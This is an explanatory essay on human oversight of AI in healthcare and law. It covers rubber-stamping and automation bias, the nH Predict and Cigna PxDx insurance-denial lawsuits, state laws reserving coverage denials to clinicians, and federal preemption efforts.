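# Keeping key decisions in human hands as AI does more of the work in healthcare and law

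## Background: doing the work and making the decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person reviews, approves or makes a decision that an AI system has helped to prepare. This is now an everyday matter in healthcare and law, where AI systems draft court filings, read scans, screen insurance claims and recommend prescription renewals. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of the 1,692 physicians surveyed used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. They used it mostly for documentation and summaries. Legislatures, courts, regulators and some companies have responded by reserving certain decisions for a qualified human. Whether these rules protect anyone depends on what that person does with the AI's output.

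### Work and decision

The work that leads to a decision is gathering facts, drafting documents and recommending a course of action. The decision is the act that binds someone, and someone is accountable for it.

When a patient has a suspicious lump in the thyroid, software can collect the earlier scans, measure how much the lump has grown, estimate the chance of cancer and draft a recommendation to operate. The operation goes ahead only if a surgeon orders it and the patient consents. If it turns out to have been unnecessary, the patient can sue the surgeon, and a medical board can investigate.

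A law office works in a similar way. For a tenant with a claim against a landlord, an AI system can sort the correspondence, find precedents and write the complaint. Filing the complaint is a different kind of act because it requires the landlord to respond, starts legal deadlines, and makes the lawyer who signed it answerable to the court for its contents.

Doing the work and making the decision are harder to separate than these examples suggest, because whoever prepares a file also shapes what the decision-maker sees. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that AI systems often define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, by turning need into a predicted cost or risk into a probability. A surgeon who reads "82% malignant" at the top of a draft starts with a different impression of the case than one who looks at the scan first.

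### Degrees of human involvement

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI's decisions take effect without approval, but a person monitors them and can step in. Under full automation, nobody reviews individual cases. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers by researchers on the subject, describes two imaginary hospitals that share a treatment-planning tool called DocBot. One is fully automated and puts DocBot's plans straight into effect. The other keeps doctors in the loop by having them review and adapt each plan. A third hospital could put a doctor on the loop by starting every treatment immediately and having the doctor watch a dashboard with a stop button.

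In practice people use these labels loosely. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces "the loop" to control engineering, where information flows from sensors to a controller and commands flow back. Among colleagues, though, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. A company can use the phrase in either sense, and Wilson and colleagues call the flattering use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. It is more informative to ask whether the decision goes through or waits if the human does nothing.

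A person whose approval is required may still contribute very little. Rubber-stamping means approving an AI's output without examining the case. A doctor who signs forty AI-drafted treatment plans in ten minutes is rubber-stamping, even if all forty are right.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It can affect even a reviewer who is trying hard. For example, a radiologist might study a scan and notice a shadow, but discount it because the software rated the scan as clear.

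Deskilling is the loss of a professional's ability through reliance on a tool. It develops slowly and makes the other problems worse, because a reviewer who can no longer read a scan unaided has no reading of their own to compare with the machine's.

### What a professional licence settles

Licensing laws already reserve many acts for people, which formally keeps the decisions involved in human hands. In the United States, generally only a licensed clinician may prescribe medicines and only a lawyer admitted to practice may represent someone else in court. States penalise people who do either without a licence, and professional boards can discipline licence holders who do it badly.

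A licence mainly governs who may sign. It does not set how long the signer must spend or which records they must open, and it does not guarantee that an employer will tolerate a refusal to sign. This mattered less when the professional who signed had usually done the work, or had supervised the junior who did, and so knew the case. When software does the work, a signature no longer implies that knowledge. Malpractice suits and disciplinary proceedings remain available, but they come after the harm, and only if somebody notices that the signer did not really review the work. Ji makes the related point that professionals' judgement can weaken while their formal authority stays unchanged.

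### How the human role shrinks

A company can lose human control over decisions without any executive deciding to remove it. Suppose it employs clinicians to check AI recommendations at ten minutes each, or 48 cases in an eight-hour day. The software is usually right, the clinicians mostly agree with it, and their salaries are now the largest cost left in the process. A manager raises the target to 96 cases and later to 160, which leaves three minutes per case. A clinician can agree with one click, but disagreeing means reading the record, writing a justification, perhaps phoning a colleague, and then explaining to a supervisor why they finished fewer cases that day. Clinicians start to override the AI less often, which looks like proof that it needs less checking and supports raising the target again.

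Careful review also reduces the saving that justified buying the software. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the MIT economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika warn that in fields such as legal services, methodically checking every AI suggestion can cancel the time saved. If a firm has already budgeted for that saving, the easiest way to recover it is to give reviewers less time.

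A nominal human reviewer still has commercial value. According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept an AI system, and even a purely symbolic human can make the process feel familiar. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the resulting harm.

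These points support rules that require reviewers to take active steps, as well as giving them a right to intervene. A clinician might have to record a finding before seeing the AI's, or give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, so that approval takes about as much effort as refusal. These steps leave a record that an outsider can inspect. They also take time, and a company under price pressure will struggle to keep them up unless its competitors must do the same.

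### Reasons for reserving a decision

The usual reason for keeping decisions in human hands is that people catch errors. Professionals often know things that the software was never given. Autor and Manyika point out that CheXpert, an AI tool for reading chest X-rays, could not process the medical histories and conversations that radiologists rely on. But reviewers need competence and enough time to catch errors, and In-Mind reports some promising examples but an uncertain overall effect.

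Reserving a decision for a human also gives an injured person someone to hold responsible. Nobody can strike a model off a professional register, and several contracts may separate its developer from the patient. This argument holds even if the human is no more accurate than the machine, but not when a company blames an employee who had neither the time nor the authority to decide otherwise.

The person affected by a decision may also want a hearing. Research that In-Mind summarises finds that people expect a human to consider their individual circumstances and to be easier to persuade than an AI. Ji complains that writing on oversight centres on the judge or physician, when the person being judged also needs room to understand, question and reshape the judgement. A patient does not get that room by talking to a doctor who has no power to change the outcome.

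Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reported a Gallup poll on 13 November 2026 in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026), a short summary of what appears to be the same poll, reports that 36% of primary care clinicians believe their patients are comfortable with AI-driven decisions. That is 20 points lower than the patients' own figure, which would put the latter at about 56%. Yesil adds that 89% of healthcare providers had used AI in the past year, but only 20% had received formal training in it. Most of the clinicians patients rely on to override AI have therefore had no formal training in using it.

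A June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults found less favorable views of AI than Gallup did. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 47% expect AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10% expect it to improve. Sixty percent would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, and 30% would be comfortable, according to the news report *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). As reported, that question did not mention a clinician who could override the AI, which may explain much of the difference from Gallup's result. Respondents' views also varied by task. While 26% would accept AI translating health information with no human review, 5% would let AI make insurance decisions on its own, and 46% wanted no AI in those decisions at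 all.

Trust is the weakest of these reasons on its own. Patients cannot see whether the doctor examined the case, so a signature can be enough to win their trust. A doctor's approval does not make DocBot's diagnoses more accurate, as In-Mind's article notes, but patients may believe them more.

Finally, people who keep making decisions stay able to make them. Autor and Manyika cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little recent practice in flying by hand, and they stalled an aircraft that was still able to fly. Autor and Manyika fear a similar loss of skill in the professions, where AI is taking over tasks that surgical residents and research assistants learn from. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of doctors were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and the concern was more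 pronounced among those with under ten years in practice. Experiments have begun to test how far the fear is justified. If it is, requiring a human to sign off on decisions will not be enough to preserve these skills, because people develop them by doing the work.

### The case against a compulsory human

When the AI is more accurate than the professional, compulsory human review can make results worse. In-Mind's article supposes that DocBot is right in 90% of cases and the doctors in 80%, and asks how often the doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, DocBot makes 100 errors. If the doctors correct half of them, they gain 50 correct plans. They lose that gain if they also wrongly change 50 of the 900 correct plans, which is less than 6%.

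In general, if the AI's accuracy is *a*, review raises accuracy only when

(share of AI errors corrected) ÷ (share of correct outputs spoiled) > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

To break even when the system is 90% accurate, a reviewer has to be 9 times as likely to correct an error as to make a correct answer wrong. At 99% accuracy, the reviewer has to be 99 times as likely. So the more accurate the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve the results. But the formula treats all errors as equal, and a reviewer who misses most small mistakes but stops the occasional lethal one may still be well worth having.

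Published studies point in a similar direction. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations lost ground in decision tasks and gained in tasks of creating content. They also lost where the AI was the stronger partner. This is awkward for anyone who defends reserved decisions on grounds of accuracy, since humans and AI seem to combine well in drafting, where few rules demand a human, and poorly in deciding, where many do. (An experimental decision task is of course a much simpler thing than a surgeon's order.)

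Radiologists did no better on average with the AI tool CheXpert than without it, although the tool outperformed two-thirds of them. Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design, which gave doctors little way to tell when to trust it. The doctors often overrode it when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain. A better tool might recover some of the lost accuracy, but a rule that merely adds a human will not.

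Review also costs money and causes delay, and where no professional is available, a rule that requires one effectively denies people service. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a survey of more than 5,500 US adults by the West Health-Gallup Center in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they were unable to pay. PBS also reports signs that some Americans turn to AI because they struggle to get professional care. For these people, the realistic alternative to unreviewed AI may be no help. Under a strict review rule, they can get advice from a chatbot but not the prescription it suggests. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer is in much the same position.

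The access argument also has problems. In the same survey, 11% of recent users told Gallup that AI had given them information or advice they believed was unsafe, and a person without a doctor has nobody to catch unsafe advice. Poorer people are also less comfortable with automated care. In the Pew survey, 22% of lower-income adults were comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, compared with 43% of higher-income adults.

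In *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) argues that questions of fact should go to whichever tool is more accurate, while judgements about conflicting values should stay with people. He expects many fields to follow chess, where a good player with a good computer beat either alone for some years, until the best computer alone became stronger than the pair. Medical and legal decisions, however, rarely involve only one kind of question. Whether the lump in the thyroid is malignant is a question of fact, but whether a frail patient of 84 should have it removed depends on which risks that patient would rather live with. The surgeon has to settle both questions before deciding whether to operate.

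## Insurers' refusals to pay for care, and the laws that reserve them to clinicians

In the United States, a patient and surgeon who have agreed on an operation may still need a health insurer to agree to pay for it. If the insurer refuses, the patient may go without, since few patients can pay for surgery or a month in a nursing home themselves. Insurers save money when they refuse, so they have reason to want software that makes refusals cheaper to issue. Several state legislatures have responded with laws that allow only a clinician to refuse coverage but don't require one to approve it.

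### How an insurer decides whether to pay

Prior authorization is the approval that an insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment. If a doctor wants a patient to have a knee scan, for example, the doctor's office sends the insurer codes for the procedure and the diagnosis, usually with some notes. Software checks that the plan covers such scans and compares the request with written criteria, which might require six weeks of physiotherapy first. If everything matches, the insurer may approve the request automatically. Otherwise, a nurse typically reads the file and either approves the request or passes it to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer.

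The medical director decides whether the treatment is medically necessary, meaning clinically justified and therefore covered. A decision to deny, reduce or end coverage on medical grounds is called an adverse determination. The patient can appeal, usually to the insurer first and then to an independent reviewer.

*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, explains that insurers also apply this test during and after care. A refusal before treatment may mean that the patient goes without it. A refusal during a stay in a nursing facility means that the patient has to leave or start paying, and one after treatment leaves somebody with a bill.

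Insurers can use software at any of these points. They have long used decision trees, which are fixed rules that a person can read, to approve routine requests. Newer tools learn from an insurer's past claims to predict how it would decide the next one, so they can also learn its past mistakes. KFF cites a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators, in which 84% of 93 insurers in 16 states used AI or machine learning. That figure covers uses from disease management to prior authorization, so it does not measure how many insurers use AI to refuse care.

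### nH Predict and the Lokken case

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in the spring of 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. In November 2023 Lokken's estate became the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action against UnitedHealth Group.

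The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program developed by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 for $2.5 billion. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, then estimates how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital and gives a target discharge date.

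A family can reasonably use an estimate like this to plan, for example by arranging for somebody to be at home on day 18 if the expected stay is about 17 days. But the estimate only describes how long similar patients stayed. Medical necessity depends on the individual patient, who may have caught an infection on day 12 or may live up two flights of stairs, so somebody still has to find out whether that patient is ready to leave.

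The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's staff were not free to find that out. Drawing on reporting by the medical news site STAT, they allege that managers set a target of keeping stays in skilled nursing facilities within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the projections. Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents contained this target for 2023. On a 17-day projection, 1% is about four hours. No coordinator could hit that for each patient, so the target presumably applied to an average across patients. An employee could then give one patient extra days, but would have to offset them by sending others home earlier than projected.

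UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage, and that it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. It has described the tool as a guide that helps caregivers and families plan a patient's care. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), the company insists that medical directors make the decisions. In its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's family appealed and that the plan did not cover his later care, but denies the allegations about the 1% target and the discipline.

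Under either account, a doctor could have signed every denial. The accounts differ over whether that doctor, and the coordinators who prepared the file, could disagree with the projection without having it count against them at their next performance review, which nobody can determine by inspecting the software.

A US Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) recounts. The timing suggests that the software may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase alone doesn't show how much was due to the software.

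### What the "90% error rate" counts

Posts about the case often cite a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The phrase comes from the opening of the complaint, but the plaintiffs did not test the program's predictions. They later state "upon information and belief" (meaning they believe it but don't claim direct knowledge) that over 90% of claim denials are reversed, either in an internal appeal or before a federal administrative law judge. They add that over 80% of prior authorization denials are reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth answers that the 90% figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, including other companies' plans.

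The number is a share of *appealed* denials, no matter whose denials it covers, and appeals are rare. The complaint says roughly 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a KFF study of a different market, the individual plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. Potter gives better figures for Medicare Advantage. In 2023, insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests, patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

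To get from there to the error rate of all denials, one needs a number that nobody has:

share of all denials that were wrong = (share appealed × share of those that were wrong) + (share not appealed × share of those that were wrong)

Suppose that every successful appeal corrected an error and every failed one did not. By Potter's figures, 12% of denials were appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, so 9.6% of all denials were wrong and were overturned. The total error rate also depends on how many of the unappealed 88% were wrong, which is unknown. If none were, the total is 9.6%. If a fifth were, it is about 27%, and if all were, it is about 98%. The complaint's own figures are consistent with an even wider range, from about 0.2% to nearly 100%.

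The unappealed denials may have been sounder on the whole, because patients with strong cases and determined doctors are more likely to appeal. But the plaintiffs also argue that the sickest patients are the least able to fight a denial, and some of those patients will have had excellent cases.

A reversal does not always correct an error, either. An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a missing record, in which case the denial may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time. It may also pay because defending the denial would cost more. The plaintiffs themselves accuse UnitedHealth of paying the claims in the few appeals that reach the late stages, to keep them out of court. If so, some reversals are legal tactics, and the reversal rate is a less reliable measure of error than the complaint's argument requires.

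Finally, a program's error rate should cover everything it predicts, including the stays that nobody disputed. For nH Predict, the obvious measure would be the gap between the days it projected and the days patients needed. If the plaintiffs are right, this is difficult to obtain from UnitedHealth's own records, because when an insurer stops paying on the projected day, many patients leave then and the projection looks accurate.

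The reversal figures still look bad for insurers. By Potter's numbers, patients won reversals of about 300,000 Medicare Advantage denials in one year. Four out of five challenged denials are overturned, so denials badly need closer review before insurers issue them.

### What the courts have decided about nH Predict

In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let two of the plaintiffs' seven state-law claims proceed. Medicare patients are required to finish a four-level appeals process before they sue, which no plaintiff had done. Judge John Tunheim waived the requirement because the alleged harm was irreparable and because, on the plaintiffs' account, the process was futile. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the rare claim that got near the end of the process. A judge must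 assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

Most of the case then failed because federal standards for Medicare Advantage override state laws on the same plans, except those on licensing and solvency. This ended the claims for insurance bad faith, unfair practices and three other wrongs. The claims for breach of contract and for failing to deal fairly under the contract survived, because a court can resolve them by reading the company's own documents. UnitedHealth had told its members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care, and the remaining issue is whether it kept that promise.

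The case therefore rests on a company's description of its own process, not on any statute about AI. The promise is also loose, since "clinical services staff" may include people who are not doctors. Another insurer could avoid this kind of claim by promising less.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its policies on claims from skilled nursing facilities since January 2017, material on nH Predict's design goals and on whether the company meant it to replace physicians, and documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations on post-acute care, along with its internal AI Review Board's documents about the tool. It may withhold the program's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines. UnitedHealth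 objected that some requests rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage determinations, and the magistrate judge left that dispute for later.

Without the code and the data, the plaintiffs will struggle to prove that nH Predict is inaccurate, but the surviving claims do not require them to. Even an accurate program could have replaced the promised clinicians, and the evaluation and discipline records are better evidence of whether it did than the code would be.

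A trial is at least a year away. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) makes the motion to certify a class due on 31 December 2026 and sets the date for trial readiness at about 6 December 2027. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs opposed the request as too late in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The defence matters because one of the plaintiffs' theories of damages is that every member overpaid, since insurance is worth more when a clinician decides claims than when a program does. If the court accepts that theory, someone will have to estimate how much more the insurance would have been worth with clinicians deciding.

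### Cigna's batches of denials

UnitedHealth disputes that software made its decisions. At Cigna, another large insurer, the dispute is over how little a doctor can do and still be the one who decides. Cigna's PxDx process flags claims in which the treatment does not match preset criteria, and doctors then sign the denials in batches. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the news organisation ProPublica reported from company documents that Cigna doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

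At that pace, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each they would take 50,000.

Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits that followed were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its formal reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It also argued that the process complies with the law because its medical directors review the claims and approve or deny them.

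There is a reasonable argument somewhere behind this. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who opens the file will learn nothing that changes the answer, and the medical judgement went into writing the rule. The difficulty is that medical necessity usually has exceptions. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first-named plaintiff, had a claim for an ultrasound denied although Cigna's policy treats that scan as necessary for women at increased risk of ovarian cancer. Whether a patient belongs to that group is the kind of fact that sits in her medical record. (The judge later found that PxDx had not handled her claim, so it illustrates the problem without being an instance of it.)

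Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that Cigna could not read this as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). That reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan, even under the most deferential standard of review.

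Drozd then applied a California statute that does not mention AI but allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. As in Minnesota, he was ruling on the plaintiffs' allegations, and Cigna can still contest the facts. Taking the allegations as true, he concluded that the algorithm was issuing the denials, and that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request "cannot even provide oversight". His ruling makes clear that a signature alone may not amount to a decision.

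The case has moved slowly. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which proposes that the remaining plaintiffs ask for class certification by 29 October 2026 and that briefing finish in March 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### Why the laws cover refusals and not approvals

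Almost all the state laws that KFF reviewed concern decisions about medical necessity. Their rules on human review apply only to denials, so an insurer may let software approve any number of requests.

These laws cover refusals and not approvals mainly because an approval follows the recommendation of the treating doctor, who has examined the patient, and the patient presumably wants the care. A refusal overrides that doctor, often without anyone at the insurer having met the patient. Insurers also have their own reasons to avoid paying for too much care, so legislatures have less need to make them careful about approvals.

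A rule limited to refusals is also much cheaper than one covering every decision. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023, of which 3.2 million were denials. At ten minutes each, reviewing every decision would occupy over 4,000 full-time clinicians, while reviewing only the denials would take about 270 for the entire market. The actual number needed under the narrower rule would be higher, because clinicians would also have to read the doubtful requests that they end up approving. The industry can still afford this, given that UnitedHealth Group alone earned about $32 billion from its operations that year.

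The rule also avoids part of the problem with compulsory review. Reviewers who see only proposed refusals cannot overturn a correct approval, so the worst they can do is approve care that the plan should have refused.

Wrongly approving a claim can also do harm. Emerson (2026), in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*, reports that six employers are suing the company over allegedly improper claim approvals and undisclosed fees. These employers fund their own health plans and hire UnitedHealth to run them, so the money it approves is theirs. We can be less sure that an insurer will guard against overpayment when it is spending a client's money. Unnecessary treatment can also injure patients. And KFF notes that hospitals now use AI to choose billing codes that pay higher rates, which gives them a way to find out what an automatic approval system will accept.

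Letting software approve requests on its own also affects the clinician who reviews the rest. If the software approves every request that passes its test, the clinician sees only requests that failed. The clinician knows this before opening a file, and may start by looking for a reason to refuse.

An insurer can limit or delay care without refusing it, for example by approving 19 days of rehabilitation when the doctor asked for 40, or by leaving a request unanswered for three weeks. A law that covered only outright denials would therefore be easy to get around. California's SB 1120 deals with this by barring software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity.

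Refusals on administrative grounds mostly fall outside these laws. KFF gives the example of deciding whether the plan excludes a type of care altogether. Another plaintiff in the Cigna case, Amanda Bredlow, had a claim rejected because a procedure code was "missing or invalid". For the patient this is still a refusal, but a law about medical necessity does not require a clinician to review it. An insurer could therefore reduce its clinical denials by rejecting more claims for faults in the paperwork.

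### What the state laws require of the clinician

As of April 2026, nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights, which cites KFF. At least 25 had issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the state regulators' association. The wording of the nine states' laws differs a good deal, although news reports say that each "requires a human". A useful test, based on PxDx, is whether a law would stop a doctor from signing a batch of 1,000 denials prepared by software, at about a second each, without opening any of the files.

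| Law and date in force | Rule for denials on medical grounds | Would the one-second signature comply? |
|---|---|---|
| California, earlier statute | Only a competent licensed clinician may deny or modify a request | On a literal reading, perhaps; Judge Drozd read it to require more |
| California SB 1120, January 2025 | A clinician decides after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | No |
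| Texas SB 815, September 2025 | No automated system may make the determination "wholly or partly" | No, if the software's recommendation counts as part of the determination |
| Nebraska LB 77, January 2026 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the "sole basis" | Arguably yes |
| Arizona HB 2175, July 2026 | A medical director reviews each case individually and exercises independent medical judgement | No |

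Nebraska's wording is the weakest of these. An algorithm is no longer the "sole" basis for a decision if the insurer can point to one other consideration, such as a glance at the diagnosis or the coverage policy, so a decision made almost entirely by software would pass. If the doctor had read nothing, a strict court could still hold that the algorithm was the only basis. Illinois also forbids the sole use of an "algorithmic automated process", but adds the stronger requirement that only a "clinical peer" may make the adverse determination.

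Texas takes the opposite approach, and its rule may be too strict to apply literally. Suppose a doctor reads an AI recommendation, finds it persuasive and denies the request. If the system has "partly" made that determination, the law forbids a common and possibly useful way of working. If it has not, because the doctor formally decided, then the doctor with the batch can use the same defence. The law permits automated systems for administrative support, which gives insurers an incentive to describe their tools as administrative support. Texas does, however, let its insurance commissioner inspect a reviewer's use of such a system at any time, so the commissioner can check what the software actually did.

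California and Arizona regulate what the reviewing clinician does. California's SB 1120 lists what the clinician must consider, including the patient's history, so a doctor who never opened the record cannot have complied. Arizona requires individual review, which rules out deciding cases in batches, and forbids the medical director from relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. That ban covers recommendations from nurses, outside contractors, simple rule-checkers and AI alike, so an insurer gains nothing by arguing over whether its software counts as AI.

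Cigna denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", which would matter a great deal under a law that covers only AI. PxDx would be hard to exclude from California's SB 1120, which applies to artificial intelligence, algorithms and other software tools, according to Holland & Knight's *state ai health tracker*. Nebraska's law refers to an AI-based algorithm, and a program that compares two codes against a list may not be AI in any ordinary sense. The Nebraska law could therefore fail to cover PxDx, the best-documented case of one-second denials, even though that case inspired it.

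Some provisions govern the tool rather than the reviewer. Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorization to base determinations on the patient's clinical history and circumstances. Washington's SB 5395 requires insurers to apply AI tools "fairly and equitably" and without discrimination. These duties address real problems. KFF, for example, cites a study in which algorithms that used past spending as a measure of medical need greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients. But an insurer could comply by using good software and having a doctor sign whatever it produces.

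Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to patients, doctors and the state. Disclosure helps only people who understand it. Randall Rentsch, one of the plaintiffs against Cigna, received a denial letter that mentioned PxDx, but he says he learned what that meant from the ProPublica article.

Even the stronger wordings are hard to enforce. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum review time or number of files opened. A medical director in Arizona who spends 20 seconds on each case and always agrees with the software has probably broken the law, but a patient with a single denial letter cannot prove it. In the Cigna case, the crucial evidence was an average over hundreds of thousands of decisions, which became public only because reporters obtained documents. Regulators could routinely request the same figures. Without such checks, the difference between "sole basis" and "independent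 judgement" may affect court cases more than it affects how insurers review claims.

### Whom the state laws reach

Many Americans with private insurance get no protection from these laws. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance, and hire an insurer to process the claims. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, generally exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance law. KFF reports that most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans.

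Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* reports that state laws cover about 90 million people but not the 156 million in employer plans. The second figure seems too high, because some employers buy insurance, which states can regulate. As Drozd's ruling explains, ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, except those that regulate insurance. To qualify for this exception, a law must be aimed at insurers and must substantially affect how they and their customers share risk. California's rule qualified because people in the state can no longer accept a lower premium in return for letting something other than a clinician decide medical necessity.

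As a result, two people with the same insurer's logo on their cards may have different rights. California's law protects a person whose employer buys insurance, but not one whose employer funds its own plan.

ERISA itself requires a "full and fair" review of every claim and obliges those who run a plan to act in its members' interest. The Department of Labor has not yet explained what a full and fair review means when AI is involved. But it sued a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity case by case, and the settlement created a fund for the affected patients. The case may not have involved AI, but it suggests that the department could provide much of the same protection as the new state laws by enforcing ERISA's existing wording.

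State laws also largely cannot protect people in Medicare Advantage, like the plaintiffs in *Lokken*. The provision that eliminated most of the plaintiffs' claims overrides state law on these plans in general, so a statute like SB 1120 probably could not have helped Gene Lokken even if Wisconsin had passed one. People in these plans depend instead on federal regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024, which bar insurers from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores individual circumstances. A health professional must also review denials based on medical necessity.

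Whether the one-second signature would satisfy that rule depends on what "review" means. Drozd's reasoning suggests that it should not, but he was interpreting a different text. The Biden administration also proposed rules on bias in these insurers' AI, but the Trump administration did not finalise them. The rules for private plans in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any denial, but do not mention AI.

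### Medicare's own experiment

States are restricting AI in coverage decisions, but the federal government is introducing it in traditional Medicare, which has required prior authorization for few services. The program made fewer than 400,000 prior authorization decisions in 2023, or about one per hundred members, compared with nearly two per member in Medicare Advantage.

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction model, or WISeR, began to change this in January 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, hired technology companies that use AI to help review requests for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS chose services it considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds. It has said that licensed clinicians, not machines, will make any decision to refuse a request.

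So WISeR keeps a human in the loop, but its payment terms are concerning. The contractors receive a share of what Medicare saves, and the clinicians who refuse requests work for the contractors. An ordinary insurer also has an interest in refusing, but it risks losing unhappy members to competitors, whereas a WISeR contractor has no members to lose. CMS can audit the contractors' decisions and penalise poor ones, and the scheme's fairness depends heavily on how well it does so.

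Outsiders have had trouble finding out how the tools work, and KFF reports that attempts to get information have ended in litigation. Three of the six states, Arizona, Texas and Washington, have passed laws on AI in coverage decisions, but a state cannot impose its insurance rules on a federal programme. A Texan who moves from state-regulated insurance to traditional Medicare therefore loses the right not to have care denied, wholly or partly, by an automated system.

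### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Trump administration wants one that would override many state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried and failed to add a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a budget law. In a plan published that July, the administration recommended withholding AI-related federal funds from states with "burdensome" rules. In December an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in a 2026 framework the White House asked Congress to override "cumbersome" ones.

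The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* points out that an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, but acknowledges that the threat of a federal lawsuit puts pressure on states. A legislature that expects to spend years in court may pass a weaker bill, or none.

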